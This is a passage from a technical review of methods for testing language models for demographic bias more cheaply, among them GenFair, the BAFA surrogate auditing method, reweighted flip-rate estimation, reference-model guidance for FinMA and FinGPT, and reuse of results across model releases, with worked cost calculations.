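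GenFair fills 15 templates with attributes to produce 3,000 prompts. It makes variants from different classes, then strengthens, negates or replaces some of the details, and finally moves others to an extreme, such as from no children to many. This gave 37,000 original prompts, of which Srinivasan and Abdel used the first 7,000. They compared these with 7,000 prompts from plain templates and 7,000 from ASTRAEA, an earlier method that builds sentences from grammar rules. A pair counted as a fault if the tone of the model's answer changed between the two prompts, such as from happy to sad.

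| Source of the originals | Fault detection rate, GPT-4.0 | Fault detection rate, LLaMA 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Plain templates | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| ASTRAEA | 0.39 | 0.36 |

These rates overstate bias. In the worked example, the original describes a young woman who is a beginner engineer and wants career advice, and the mutant describes a young man who is a senior engineer, so good advice for the two would differ. Another relation changes a nurse who "is recognized" for exceptional care into one who "is not recognized", and still expects the same tone. Srinivasan and Abdel also used no neutral control, such as a paraphrase, to show how often the tone changes anyway.

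All three sets of prompts went through the same relations, so GenFair's prompts did produce more changes of tone. Partitioning may not be the reason, however, because the prompts may also contain more details for the model to respond to. The ASTRAEA sentences were also barely readable. Their perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, was 6,722, against 291 for GenFair and 116 for the templates. Taking the first 7,000 prompts instead of a random 7,000 may also have left out some templates.

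Partitioning is still a sensible way to plan a campaign, as long as the model treats the members of a class alike. It does not always do so with names. In most of Facchini's tests of start-up funding, dropping a single name was enough to reverse one of the smaller effects of origin, so a tester who used one name for each origin could have reached the opposite conclusion. Drawing a new random member of the class for each original is safer and requires no more tests.

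### Finding the words that influence the answer

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, chose which words to change by measuring how much each one influences the model. One of their measures hides a word and records the effect:

influence of a word = score for the full text − score with the word hidden

On four small models that classified film reviews, news and software problems, changing the most influential words produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler rules did. "Verified" means that a program rated the new text as fluent and the same in meaning. Its ratings aren't always convincing. In one example, "a fresh perspective" became "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which could reasonably change the sentiment.

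In a bias test, the dictionary already fixes which words to change, but the same measure could help choose which original sentences to test. If hiding "American" barely changes the score, the tester might skip its five replacements and save four calls overall. This shortcut could miss bias, because a model may treat "American" as the default, so that hiding it changes little, yet give a very different score when the word is "Chinese". Before relying on the shortcut, a tester should run all the replacements on a sample of the sentences it would skip.

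### Measuring a gap with fewer calls

Hartmann and colleagues set out to measure bias rather than collect examples of it. Their method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), estimates the gap in a model's performance between two groups, calculated as the AUC for one group minus the AUC for the other. For a toxicity detector, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

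BAFA relies on surrogates, small models that imitate the one under test. It works as follows:

1. The tester runs the model on a few texts, one for each combination of group and correct label.
2. The tester trains two surrogates, both versions of a small language model called BERT. Each must come within 0.01 of every score the real model has given so far. Within that limit, the training pushes one surrogate towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest.
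3. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the current estimate.
4. Both surrogates score the remaining texts, and the tester runs the real model on the 16 where they disagree most. Groups and labels that are scarce among the texts so far get extra weight.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 until the interval is narrow enough.

Suppose the surrogates are consistent with any gap from 0.05 to 0.21, so the estimate is 0.13, give or take 0.08. For one comment, the first surrogate predicts a toxicity score of 0.90 and the second predicts 0.30. Running the real model on that comment will show that at least one of them is wrong, and correcting it will tend to narrow the interval. The tester would learn much less from a comment that they score at 0.82 and 0.80.

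BAFA's surrogates don't have to be good imitations, because BAFA uses them only to find which gaps are still possible and which texts would narrow them down. It therefore needs fewer answers than the single surrogate that Hartmann and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, which took 500 to 750 answers to reproduce the gap.

They tested it on about 50,000 online comments and 50,000 short biographies. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error to fall below 0.02. In the middle row, the tester trains the surrogates but still picks the texts at random within groups.

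| Method | Comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Random within groups | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Random within groups, with surrogates | 457 | 512 |
| BAFA | 144 | 340 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than random sampling on the comments and 5 times fewer on the biographies. Most of the reduction came from using surrogates to estimate the gap. Choosing the texts better cut the number of queries by a further factor of 3.2 on the comments and 1.5 on the biographies.

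The biographies are the better guide to a real audit. For the comments, Hartmann and colleagues had trained a model to be biased by giving it wrong labels for comments about marginalised groups. Its gap was large, about 0.14, and it was a version of BERT, so the surrogates were well suited to imitating it. For the biographies, they used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model with a natural gap of 0.02 to 0.045. The figure of 5,956 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652, so the true saving on the comments could be closer to ninefold.

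BAFA's advantage over random sampling is smaller when the target is looser. BAFA took 148 queries to get the average error on the biographies below 0.05, compared with 212 for random sampling. After 100 queries, BAFA's average error was larger, at 0.098 against 0.058.

A tester also has to know when to stop. Hartmann and colleagues could see when the error fell below 0.02 because they knew the true gap, but in practice a tester has only the interval. The interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time on the comments, but only 33% to 37% of the time on the biographies. It missed by about 0.01 on average, which is a lot when the gap itself may be only 0.02. A tester who trusted the interval could stop too early and report a misleadingly precise result.

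### When are surrogates worth training?

BAFA replaces model calls with computation on the tester's own machine. A full run of 75 rounds took about 4 to 6 hours on one GPU. Stopping after 340 queries on the biographies would take about an hour and a half, or about $3 if a GPU rents for $2 an hour. The table compares this with the price of the 1,408 calls that BAFA saved on the biographies, at the per-call costs in the earlier examples.

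| Model under test | Value of 1,408 calls |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, one-word answers | $2.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $58 |
| An agent at $1.84 per run | $2,600 |

For a classifier with short answers, random sampling costs about as much as BAFA and is much simpler. BAFA makes more sense for models that reason at length, for agents, or when a developer limits the number of requests, provided the system gives a suitable score.

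Unlike mutation tests, it also needs the correct label for every text in the corpus, because AUC compares toxic texts with non-toxic ones. Labelling 50,000 texts at ten seconds each would take about 140 hours and could easily cost more than the calls it saves.

The model must also give a numerical score, because a bare "toxic" or "not toxic" gives the surrogates too little to match. Hartmann and colleagues obtained scores from GPT-4.1-mini by prompting it for its confidence in each of 28 occupations, from 0 to 100. This makes the instructions and answers longer, and the stated confidence may behave differently from the answer the model would normally give.

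They suggest that the approach could work for other measures of bias. A version for flip rates wouldn't need labels, but the surrogates would have to predict small differences between nearly identical texts. If each predicted score can be off by 0.01, the difference between two scores can be off by 0.02. That would be 40% of the shift if swapping a pronoun typically moves the score by 0.05.

### Why chosen tests overstate the flip rate

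A tester who picks the pairs most likely to flip will find more flips, but the share of those pairs that flip is a poor estimate of the share across the whole corpus. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar problem with power sampling, which favours texts on which the model's output is borderline. It needed 8,436 queries on the comments and 5,396 on the biographies, more than random sampling did on either. They warn that it can concentrate on a narrow part of the corpus and bias the sample.

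The distortion is easy to correct if the tester knows how likely each pair was to enter the sample. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are risky and flip 20% of the time, while the other 9,000 are ordinary and flip 1% of the time. That makes 200 + 90 = 290 flips, a true rate of 2.9%.

A tester who runs 500 risky pairs and 500 ordinary ones will find about 105 flips, 100 from the risky pairs and 5 from the ordinary ones. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain only about 29. But the flip rate in the tester's sample, 10.5%, is more than three times the true rate.

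To correct it, the tester counts each flip as many times as the number of pairs it represents. The 500 risky pairs stand for 1,000, so each counts twice. The 500 ordinary pairs stand for 9,000, so each counts 18 times:

(100 × 2 + 5 × 18) / 10,000 = 290 / 10,000 = 2.9%

In general, if π is the probability that a pair enters the sample, each flip counts 1/π times. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The next table shows the expected results for different ways of allocating 1,000 tests.

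| Risky pairs | Ordinary pairs | Flips found | Uncorrected rate | Corrected rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (as in the corpus) | 900 | 29 | 2.9% | 2.9% ± 1.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 105 | 10.5% | 2.9% ± 0.8 |
| 900 | 100 | 181 | 18.1% | 2.9% ± 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 20.0% | impossible to calculate |

An even split finds more than three times as many flips as random sampling and gives a slightly more precise estimate. Reducing the share of ordinary pairs further finds more flips but makes the estimate less precise. With only 100 ordinary pairs, each flip among them counts 90 times, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample happens to contain none, one or two such flips. If a tester runs only the pairs at the top of a ranking, no weighting can recover the rate, because the sample contains no information about the ordinary pairs, which make up 90% of the corpus.

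For the most precise estimate, the number of tests in each group should be proportional to

group size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the flip rate in that group. Here that means about 310 risky pairs and 690 ordinary ones. The tester needs a rough idea of p in advance, but a poor guess only makes the estimate less precise. The weights still correct the rate, because they depend on how the tester sampled and not on whether the guess was right.

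A tester can often identify risky pairs without extra calls to the model. One clue is the type of change, since FinBERT flipped far more often on body-related terms than on race. Another is the model's probability for the original sentence, which has to be run anyway. A sentence that the model calls positive with a probability of 0.52 needs a much smaller shift to change label than one at 0.97. Choosing only borderline sentences would miss some serious cases, however, because a mutation that flips a confident answer reveals a much stronger reaction than one that flips a borderline answer. Keeping a reasonable number of confident originals in the sample helps catch these cases.

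The correction becomes harder when the tester chooses pairs based on earlier results, as a genetic algorithm does. A relation can then rank first partly by luck. If 11 relations all have a true flip rate of 5% and the tester tries each on 50 pairs, the best of them will show a rate of about 10% on average. Testing that relation on new pairs gives an unbiased estimate of its own flip rate, but not of the rate for the corpus. The simplest way to estimate the overall rate is to use part of the budget for a random sample, calculate the rate from that sample alone, and use the rest of the budget to search for flips.

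## Can one model's results guide the testing of another?

A tester can identify risky pairs from the words that change or from the target model's own probabilities. Another possible guide is a cheaper reference model. The tester runs every pair on the reference, then runs only the most suspicious pairs on the expensive target. In the main study of this method, testing a fifth of the pairs found 73% of one target's flips, but the method gave no useful gain on another target of the same size. A tester therefore has to check that a reference suits the target before relying on it.

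### Five models and one set of pairs

The study, by Hadj Kacem and colleagues, also supplied the financial corpus in the earlier examples. They ran all 125,161 pairs on five models. The pairs come from 15 years of US financial news and company statements. Three of the models are small classifiers that give probabilities for the labels positive, neutral and negative. The other two, FinMA and FinGPT, are generative models built on Meta's Llama 2. The last three columns show the flip rate on intersectional pairs that involve each attribute.

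| Model | Parameters | Atomic | Intersectional | Body | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA | 7 billion | 3.99% | 3.23% | 7.48% | 2.25% | 3.29% |
| FinGPT | 7 billion | 6.05% | 5.97% | 2.77% | 6.55% | 6.07% |
| FinBERT | 110 million | 0.58% | 0.75% | 1.88% | 0.88% | 0.41% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 44 million | 0.60% | 0.75% | 1.67% | 0.89% | 0.46% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 82 million | 0.60% | 0.75% | 1.67% | 0.89% | 0.46% |

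The paper's pair counts for the three attributes add up to almost exactly twice 125,161, as they would if every pair changed two attributes. The calculations below therefore use the intersectional rates, which imply about 4,040 flips for FinMA and 7,470 for FinGPT. If the atomic pairs are additional to the 125,161, an exhaustive campaign needs more than the 142,130 calls assumed in the earlier examples.

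Hadj Kacem and colleagues suggest that organisations could reduce bias by choosing small classifiers, since the predictions of these models flipped much less often. That advice is premature because the study doesn't compare the models' accuracy, and a model that called every sentence neutral would never flip.

### Do the models flip on the same pairs?

The simplest way to reuse results is to run only the pairs that flipped on the reference model. This looks effective among the three classifiers, because more than 94% of their flips occurred on the same pairs. FinBERT flipped on about 940 pairs, so a tester could run those on another classifier and find nearly all of that classifier's flips with less than 1% of the work.

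However, this evidence is hard to trust because DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa flipped on exactly the same pairs and have the same flip rate in every column of the paper's table, including the share of hidden flips (29.95%). The same developer trained both models on financial news sentiment, so some similarity is likely. But they differ in architecture and size, and flips tend to happen where a model is nearly undecided, so two separately trained models should disagree on at least a few of several hundred such cases. The paper doesn't explain the match. The software might have loaded the same model twice or copied one set of results. Anyone with the study's code could check by comparing the two models' probabilities on a few sentences.

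Until someone does, the three classifiers are better treated as two. That leaves one comparison, between FinBERT and the other two, as evidence that small models have flips in common. Classifiers also take so little compute to run that using one's results to guide the testing of another would save little.

The two generative models had almost nothing in common. Hadj Kacem and colleagues report only 9 shared flips, and a negligible overlap with the classifiers. If FinMA and FinGPT flipped independently of each other, they would share about

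0.0323 × 0.0597 × 125,161 ≈ 241 pairs

FinMA and FinGPT share far fewer flips than chance would produce. A tester who ran only FinMA's flips on FinGPT would find fewer flips than with a random sample of the same size.

### Measuring a shift that leaves the label unchanged

Flips use only a small part of what the reference reveals, since a mutation can also move its probabilities without changing the label. Hadj Kacem and colleagues measured these movements with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a number from 0 to 1 for how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q, let M be their average, label by label. The distance is

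JSD = √[ ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) ]

where p, q and m are the probabilities that P, Q and M give to a label, and each sum runs over all the labels. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

In the invented example from the first section, the model gave "He leads the American firm to success" a probability of 0.60 for positive and 0.40 for negative. For "She leads the Asian firm to success", the probabilities were 0.49 and 0.51. The averages are 0.545 and 0.455, so

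- first sum: 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.545) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.455) = 0.00888
- second sum: 0.49 × log₂(0.49/0.545) + 0.51 × log₂(0.51/0.455) = 0.00876
- distance: √[(0.00888 + 0.00876) / 2] = 0.094

Changing only the gender lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.60 to 0.55. That gives a distance of about 0.043, even though the label stayed the same.

The measure is more sensitive when the model is confident. A fall in confidence from 0.97 to 0.96 gives a distance of 0.023, almost as much as a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 (0.026). Ordering pairs by distance therefore moves some sentences up the list even though the reference model is far from changing its prediction on them.

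On pairs that flipped FinMA's label, the classifiers' median distance was about 0.031 for intersectional changes and 0.023 for atomic ones, compared with about 0.003 and 0.002 on the other pairs. The classifiers' typical shift was thus about ten times larger when FinMA flipped, but still far too small to change most of their labels. This explains how the classifiers can predict FinMA's flips while sharing so few of them.

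### Running the largest shifts first

Hadj Kacem and colleagues then sorted all the pairs by DistilRoBERTa's distance, from largest to smallest, and counted how many of FinMA's flips a tester would find by working down the list. The first 20% of pairs contained 73% of the flips, and the first 40% contained 90%. The last column of this table is calculated from these results and FinMA's intersectional flip rate.

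| Position in the list | Share of FinMA's flips | Pairs run per flip found |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 73% | 8 |
| Next 20% | 17% | 37 |
| Last 60% | 10% | 179 |
| Random order | – | 31 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first fifth of the list. After that, each flip takes more tests to find than it would in an untested corpus, because the easy ones have already been found.

The same order failed for FinGPT. The first 40% of pairs contained only about 34% of its flips, 5.9 percentage points fewer than expected in a random order. Hadj Kacem and colleagues saw only a negligible improvement further down the list.

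Running DistilRoBERTa's own flips first gave both targets a small advantage over random order. The advantage could hardly have been larger, because DistilRoBERTa flipped on fewer than 1% of the pairs, and after those the tester has nothing to guide the order of the rest.

The paper compares the guided order with 100 random orders on FinMA and reports p-values of around 10⁻¹⁸, which is about the smallest value the test can produce with 100 comparisons. Guidance therefore reliably beat random order on FinMA. The evidence that it works on large models in general is weaker, because the study had only two such targets, and guidance succeeded on one and failed on the other.

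A simpler method might have achieved part of the gain. FinMA flipped much more often on body-related terms, which appear in 18% of the pairs. Based on the rates in the first table, a tester who ran those pairs first and then continued at random would find about 44% of FinMA's flips in the first 20% of pairs, without a reference model. The reference model therefore accounts only for the increase from 44% to 73%, which is still large. The study compares its method only with random order, and future studies should also compare it with a simple rule like this one.

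The first flips on the list may also be the least interesting, because swaps that change the meaning, such as "CEO" to "Assistant", probably rank high on the reference model and flip the target model's output too. A tester should remove these swaps from the dictionary before sorting.

### Why did it work for FinMA but not FinGPT?

The difference may come from which terms flip each model's predictions. FinMA and the classifiers all flipped most on body-related terms, while FinGPT flipped least on them. If DistilRoBERTa's largest shifts are also on body-related terms, its order puts FinGPT's least productive pairs at the top. Size and the underlying model can't explain the difference, since both targets are 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

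This would explain nearly all of FinGPT's shortfall. A tester who ran every body-related pair first and then continued at random would find about 33% of FinGPT's flips in the first 40% of pairs, close to the 34% in the study. If this explanation is right, DistilRoBERTa's results indicate which kinds of words FinGPT ignores but very little else about FinGPT.

FinGPT may also be less stable. Hadj Kacem and colleagues prompted both generative models in the way FinMA's developers recommend, which may suit FinGPT less well. FinGPT's atomic flip rates were almost the same for gender (6.10%) and race (6.13%) and only slightly lower for body-related terms (5.39%), as one might expect if the model reacts to any edit. If it also flipped on about 6% of neutral paraphrases, no reference could be expected to predict its flips.

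Neither explanation covers the strangest result, which is that FinGPT usually reacted less to the pairs that flipped FinMA than to the others. Hadj Kacem and colleagues report an effect size, Â₁₂, which here is the chance that a random pair that flipped FinMA shows a larger shift on the reference model than a random pair that didn't. An uninformative reference would score 0.5. All three classifiers scored 0.88 on atomic pairs and 0.85 on intersectional ones, while FinGPT scored 0.16 and 0.18. Perhaps FinGPT is very confident about the sentences on which FinMA is undecided, which the stored probabilities could confirm.

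A score of 0.16 is as informative as one of 0.84, because the tester can reverse the list and start with the smallest shifts. But the tester would have no reason to do so without first testing the two models together. Reversing the list wouldn't save money here either, since FinGPT costs about as much to run as FinMA.

### When does a reference pay for itself?

The tester has to run every pair on the reference before the first guided test on the target. Let *c* be the cost per pair on the reference and *C* the cost per pair on the target. To find 73% of FinMA's flips in a corpus of N pairs,

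guided cost = N × c + 0.20 × N × C

random cost = 0.73 × N × C

Guided testing is cheaper than random testing if a call to the reference model costs less than 53% as much as a call to the target. In practice the limit is a little lower, because the target also has to run the originals. The 25,032 guided mutants may come from almost all of the 16,969 originals, so the target may need up to 42,000 calls, while random testing needs about 108,300 to reach the same yield. With those figures, the limit is about 47%.

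DistilRoBERTa easily meets this condition. It has about 1.2% as many parameters as FinMA, and the computation a model needs per token is roughly proportional to its size. Guiding FinMA's tests with DistilRoBERTa's results would therefore cut the total computation needed to find 73% of FinMA's flips by about 60%.

The next table applies the same number of calls to the commercial models priced earlier. It assumes they behave like FinMA, which nobody has shown.

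| Campaign on the financial corpus | Target calls | Claude Fable 5.2, one word | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 142,130 | $256 | $5,900 |
| Random, to 73% of flips | 108,300 | $195 | $4,500 |
| Guided, to 73% of flips | 42,000 | $76 | $1,800 |

Guidance saves $119 on Fable, but the tester would still have to read roughly 2,950 flips. At two minutes each, that would take about 98 hours and cost $2,950 at $30 an hour, so the saving hardly matters. The saving matters more if the target reasons at length, or if the tester runs five wordings five times each, which multiplies the target's cost by 25 but leaves the classifier's cost unchanged.

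Long documents offer the largest savings. For the legal publisher with 2 million documents, finding 73% of the flips on Fable would cost about $412,000 with random testing and $166,000 with guidance, which includes a full pass on GPT-6 Luna as the reference. Luna replaces DistilRoBERTa here because DistilRoBERTa can read only about 512 tokens at once. The tester would need Luna's probabilities as well as its labels, but would not need the target's probabilities, so the method can work on a commercial service that returns only an answer.

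A poor reference model wastes less money than a good one saves. If the tester runs the first 40% of the list, guidance on a target like FinMA saves about 48% of the cost of running every pair, compared with random testing to the same yield. On a target like FinGPT, it wastes about 7%. Judged by money alone, guidance is worth trying if the chance of a FinMA-like result is above 13%. A small pilot can show in advance which kind of target the tester has.

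### How alike are other models?

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) provides separate evidence on how far one model's results predict another's. The study tested ten open models, each with 7 to 11 billion parameters, on 362 short English items. Each item has two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. For instance, after a sentence about a nurse finishing a night shift, the models rated how likely the continuation was to say that "she" or "he" was exhausted. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no preference.

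Two models' scores on the same items had a correlation of about 0.50, which can be enough to guide testing. Suppose the shifts in two models follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5, and the target model flips on the 3.2% of pairs where its shift is largest. The 20% of pairs with the largest shifts in the reference model would then contain about 62% of the target's flips. A correlation of about 0.6 would match the 73% found for FinMA. However, Kumar measured preferences between continuations, and the shifts caused by a mutation might be more or less strongly correlated than those preferences.

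When Kumar translated the items, a model's English scores correlated with its own scores in the other language at only 0.23, while the scores of two different models on the same translated items correlated at 0.50 to 0.58. A tester auditing a model in Hindi should therefore use another model's Hindi results as the reference, rather than the target model's own English results.

A reference should also do the same task as the target. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that affect a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its reasoning, in hiring, loans and university admissions. It then tested three of the biases found in only one task on the other two tasks. English proficiency affected decisions across tasks, but the models' reasoning left it out in loan decisions and cited it openly in hiring. The other two biases, formal writing and fluency in Spanish, were probably specific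 to a task or a model.

However, the reference doesn't have to be good at the task. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that on two tests, small models that did no better than guessing still had losses that correlated highly with those of large models. The correlation could also be high on individual examples, but it depended on the dataset.

Small models have also successfully guided accuracy tests of much larger ones. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose which texts to label when testing the 70-billion-parameter version. One of their datasets consists of financial sentences labelled by sentiment, much like the task given to FinMA. Across models, datasets and budgets, guidance reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with choosing texts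 at random. Labelling about 47% more randomly chosen texts would have the same effect.

The method did badly in one case, on a dataset of film reviews, and Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Mutation tests don't use labels, but faulty mutants could do similar damage. An ungrammatical sentence might strongly shift the reference model's output and so rank near the top of the list.

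### Do bias questions written for one model work on another?

Two other studies used language models to write questions that drew biased answers from some models, then reused those questions to test other models.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, 2026) developed open-ended questions on five fairly small or cheap models and kept the questions that worked best. In one, a male or female co-founder asks for an email proposing how to divide a company's shares. Grok-4 suggested 40% for the co-founder when he was a man, but an equal split of 33% each when she was a woman. A human check left 405 questions about sex, race and religion, which Staab and colleagues ran on nine leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

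Models were no more likely to give biased answers to questions developed using a related model, such as an older one from the same company, than to the other questions. Grok-4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like the other models, even though no models from their families were used to develop the questions. At least one model gave a biased answer to more than 65% of the questions about sex.

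These results show that the questions aren't tailored to one family, but not how much the selection helped, because Staab and colleagues didn't compare the chosen questions with unselected ones on the nine models. Questions that transferred badly to every model would also show no family effect. The average bias scores were low, between 1.4 and 2.0 on a scale from 1 (no bias) to 5 (strong bias).

Reusing questions is cheaper than developing new ones. Developing the questions cost about $150 per attribute, while running them on a new model cost about $8 at the highest prices of the time. The models used for development were 10 to 30 times cheaper than the nine leading ones, so developing questions on a leading model would have cost considerably more.

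The other study has the before-and-after comparison that this one lacks. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read both images and text. Each test shows a picture of a person and asks something that the picture can't answer, such as whether the person struggles with new technology. The correct answer is that it is impossible to tell, and a "yes" or "no" counts as biased. One language model learned to write questions that a particular target model got wrong, and another rewrote them over three rounds in response to the target's answers.

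The table gives the share of biased answers to questions about age, first for the initial set and then for the final one.

| Tested model | Questions written for InternVL3-8B | Questions written for Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 9% → 54% | 9% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12% → 69% | 11% → 59% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14% → 71% | 14% → 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% → 49% | 10% → 50% |
| InternVL3-38B | 2% → 22% | – |
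| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | – | 4% → 12% |

The questions transferred very well between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each did worse on the questions written for the other than on those written for itself. The questions worked much less well on larger models, which is discouraging for a tester who wants to save money by using a small model to test a large one. But biased answers still became about 12 times as common on InternVL3-38B and nearly 3 times as common on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so a tester would find failures faster with the transferred questions.

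Some of what transferred may not be age bias. The scoring counts a firm "no" as biased whatever the picture shows, so a model that answered "no" for young and old alike would fail every question. The final questions are also more leading. One asks whether a volunteer would expect the person to need more help than others in a technology class. A mutation test would count as bias only a difference between the answers for a young and an old face. Li and colleagues already had pictures of different age groups for each question, so they could have reported that comparison without running more tests.

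The two studies give stronger support for reusing questions between models of similar ability than for using a small model to guide the testing of a large one. Both also used questions designed to provoke bias. The results from FinMA and FinGPT remain the most direct evidence for a corpus of ordinary sentences, where flips are rare and depend on small shifts.

### Testing the reference with a small pilot

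A tester can find out whether a reference helps by running a small random sample of pairs on the target. The steps are:

1. Run every pair on the reference and sort the pairs by Jensen–Shannon distance, largest first.
2. Run random pairs on the target, with no more than one mutant per original, until ten have flipped.
3. Count how many of the ten are in the first 20% of the reference's list.

A useless reference would place two of the ten flips in the first fifth on average, and one as good as DistilRoBERTa was for FinMA would place about seven. It is sensible to use the reference if at least five of the ten are in the first fifth. A useless reference would pass this test only 3% of the time, and one that puts 73% of flips in the first fifth would pass 97% of the time.

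At FinMA's flip rate, finding ten flips takes about 310 pairs, or 620 calls. This costs about $1 on Claude Fable 5.2 with one-word answers and $26 on GPT-6.2 Astra with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A target model that flips on only 0.75% of pairs would need about 1,330 pairs to produce ten flips.

A pilot with ten flips is too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. A reference that puts 40% of the flips in the first fifth would double the yield of random testing, but it would pass this pilot only 37% of the time. With 30 flips and a threshold of 11, it would pass 71% of the time. Finding 30 flips takes about 930 pairs at FinMA's rate, which is worthwhile for the legal corpus but hardly for the financial one.

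The tester can also use the pilot to calculate Â₁₂, a measure that takes in the whole order instead of just the first fifth. With ten flips, a useless reference would usually score between about 0.32 and 0.68. The classifiers' 0.88 is well above that range and FinGPT's 0.16 is well below it, so the pilot would reveal both a reference that works normally and one that works in reverse. A tester who tries several references and keeps the best should confirm its advantage on a second small sample.

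If the reference fails, the pilot's calls still count toward a random test. They also give a rough estimate of the flip rate that doesn't depend on the reference. With 310 pairs, an estimated rate of 3.2% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A tester who wants a better estimate from the guided stage should sample pairs at random, with a higher probability for those with larger shifts, instead of working strictly down the list, and then reweight the results. Berrada and colleagues sample in a similar way and estimate the error of a single run by repeatedly resampling its reweighted results. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so a tester who uses their method should treat the margin as slightly too narrow.

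## Can results from earlier releases be reused?

A developer releasing a new version of a model may already have run a complete campaign on the old one. If so, it has the pairs, the old model's answers to them, and a conclusion such as "the model flips on 0.6% of pairs". The pairs stay usable for years, and the old answers help a tester choose which pairs to run first. The conclusion applies only to the old model, so the tester has to measure the flip rate again on the new one.

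### What can a tester keep?

A tester needs to make the pairs only once, because whether a mutant is grammatical doesn't depend on the model being tested. Reusing them can save a lot of time, since HInter took up to 21 days to generate inputs from long legal documents. Human judgments about the pairs can also be reused. Once a reviewer decides that swapping "CEO" for "Assistant" changes the meaning of a sentence, that decision holds for every later release. If two releases have 600 flips in common, reviewers need to read those only once, which saves 20 hours at two minutes per flip.

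The conclusion goes out of date much sooner, as Facchini found when GPT-4.1's biases changed but its name did not. Even a small change in a score can turn a pass into a fail. Fan and colleagues set the pass mark for each of their five benchmarks at the median score, then counted how often a new generation crossed it. On CrowS-Pairs, where no score moved by more than 8 points, six of eight generation changes crossed the mark, and no benchmark had more. Setting the mark at the median makes crossings especially likely, but a regulator who sets a limit near typical performance would have the same problem.

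An old conclusion still holds if the model is the same, and a tester who saved the model's answers can check this cheaply. The tester puts a fixed set of questions to the hosted model again and compares the new answers with the saved ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) call this method a response fingerprint and try it on 16 hosted models with 500 questions each. For the financial sentences, 500 calls to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about 90 cents. Hosted models don't reproduce their own answers exactly, so the tester first measures how often answers from the same model differ between runs. If the new answers differ from the saved ones unusually often, the old results no longer apply. Normal agreement is weaker evidence that the model is the same, because a rise in the flip rate from 0.6% to 0.9% might not change any of the 500 answers.

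### Do new versions keep their old biases?

Old answers are a good guide to a new version only if both versions react to the same things. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this on 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to choose which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated

selection bias = share of times the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − share when it is female

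They then compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The averages in the table do not reflect the direction of the bias.

| Model | Average bias before | Average bias after | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.9% | 34.1% | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9% | 29.5% | 0.98 |

The tuned models had almost the same pattern of bias, but the bias was slightly smaller. Prompting had a similar effect. When Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the task as a multiple-choice question instead of measuring how it continued the text, its average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the correlation stayed at 0.94 or higher. A tester could have used the old results to find the most biased occupations, but would have greatly overestimated the bias.

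This evidence is encouraging for reuse, but the correlations compare whole occupations, so individual sentences may have flipped much less consistently. The biases also tend to follow the real shares of men and women in American jobs, which most models probably learn from their training data. Two unrelated models might therefore correlate strongly too. For attributes other than gender, the correlation between a model's biases with and without prompting was sometimes much lower. It was at least 0.98 for age, but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

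An instruction meant to reduce bias can also reverse the pattern. When Sivakumar and colleagues began Llama 3 8B's prompts with statements that contradicted stereotypes, for example that most flutists are men, its average bias fell from 27.8% to 9.3% and the correlation became −0.47. A developer who adds such an instruction to a product should stop relying on the old results.

The findings also don't clearly extend to small classifiers such as FinBERT. Sivakumar and colleagues tested generative models, and most earlier studies of models like BERT found that biases carried over only weakly when developers trained the models further for a specific task. Those studies often used different measures of bias before and after that training, which could have hidden a real connection.

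### Rerunning the old flips

Software engineers keep the tests that once exposed a fault and rerun them after every change to the program. In bias testing, the equivalent regression set is the pairs that flipped on an earlier release. At a flip rate of 0.6%, the financial corpus yields about 750 such pairs. Running them on a new release takes at most 1,500 calls, about 1% of an exhaustive campaign.

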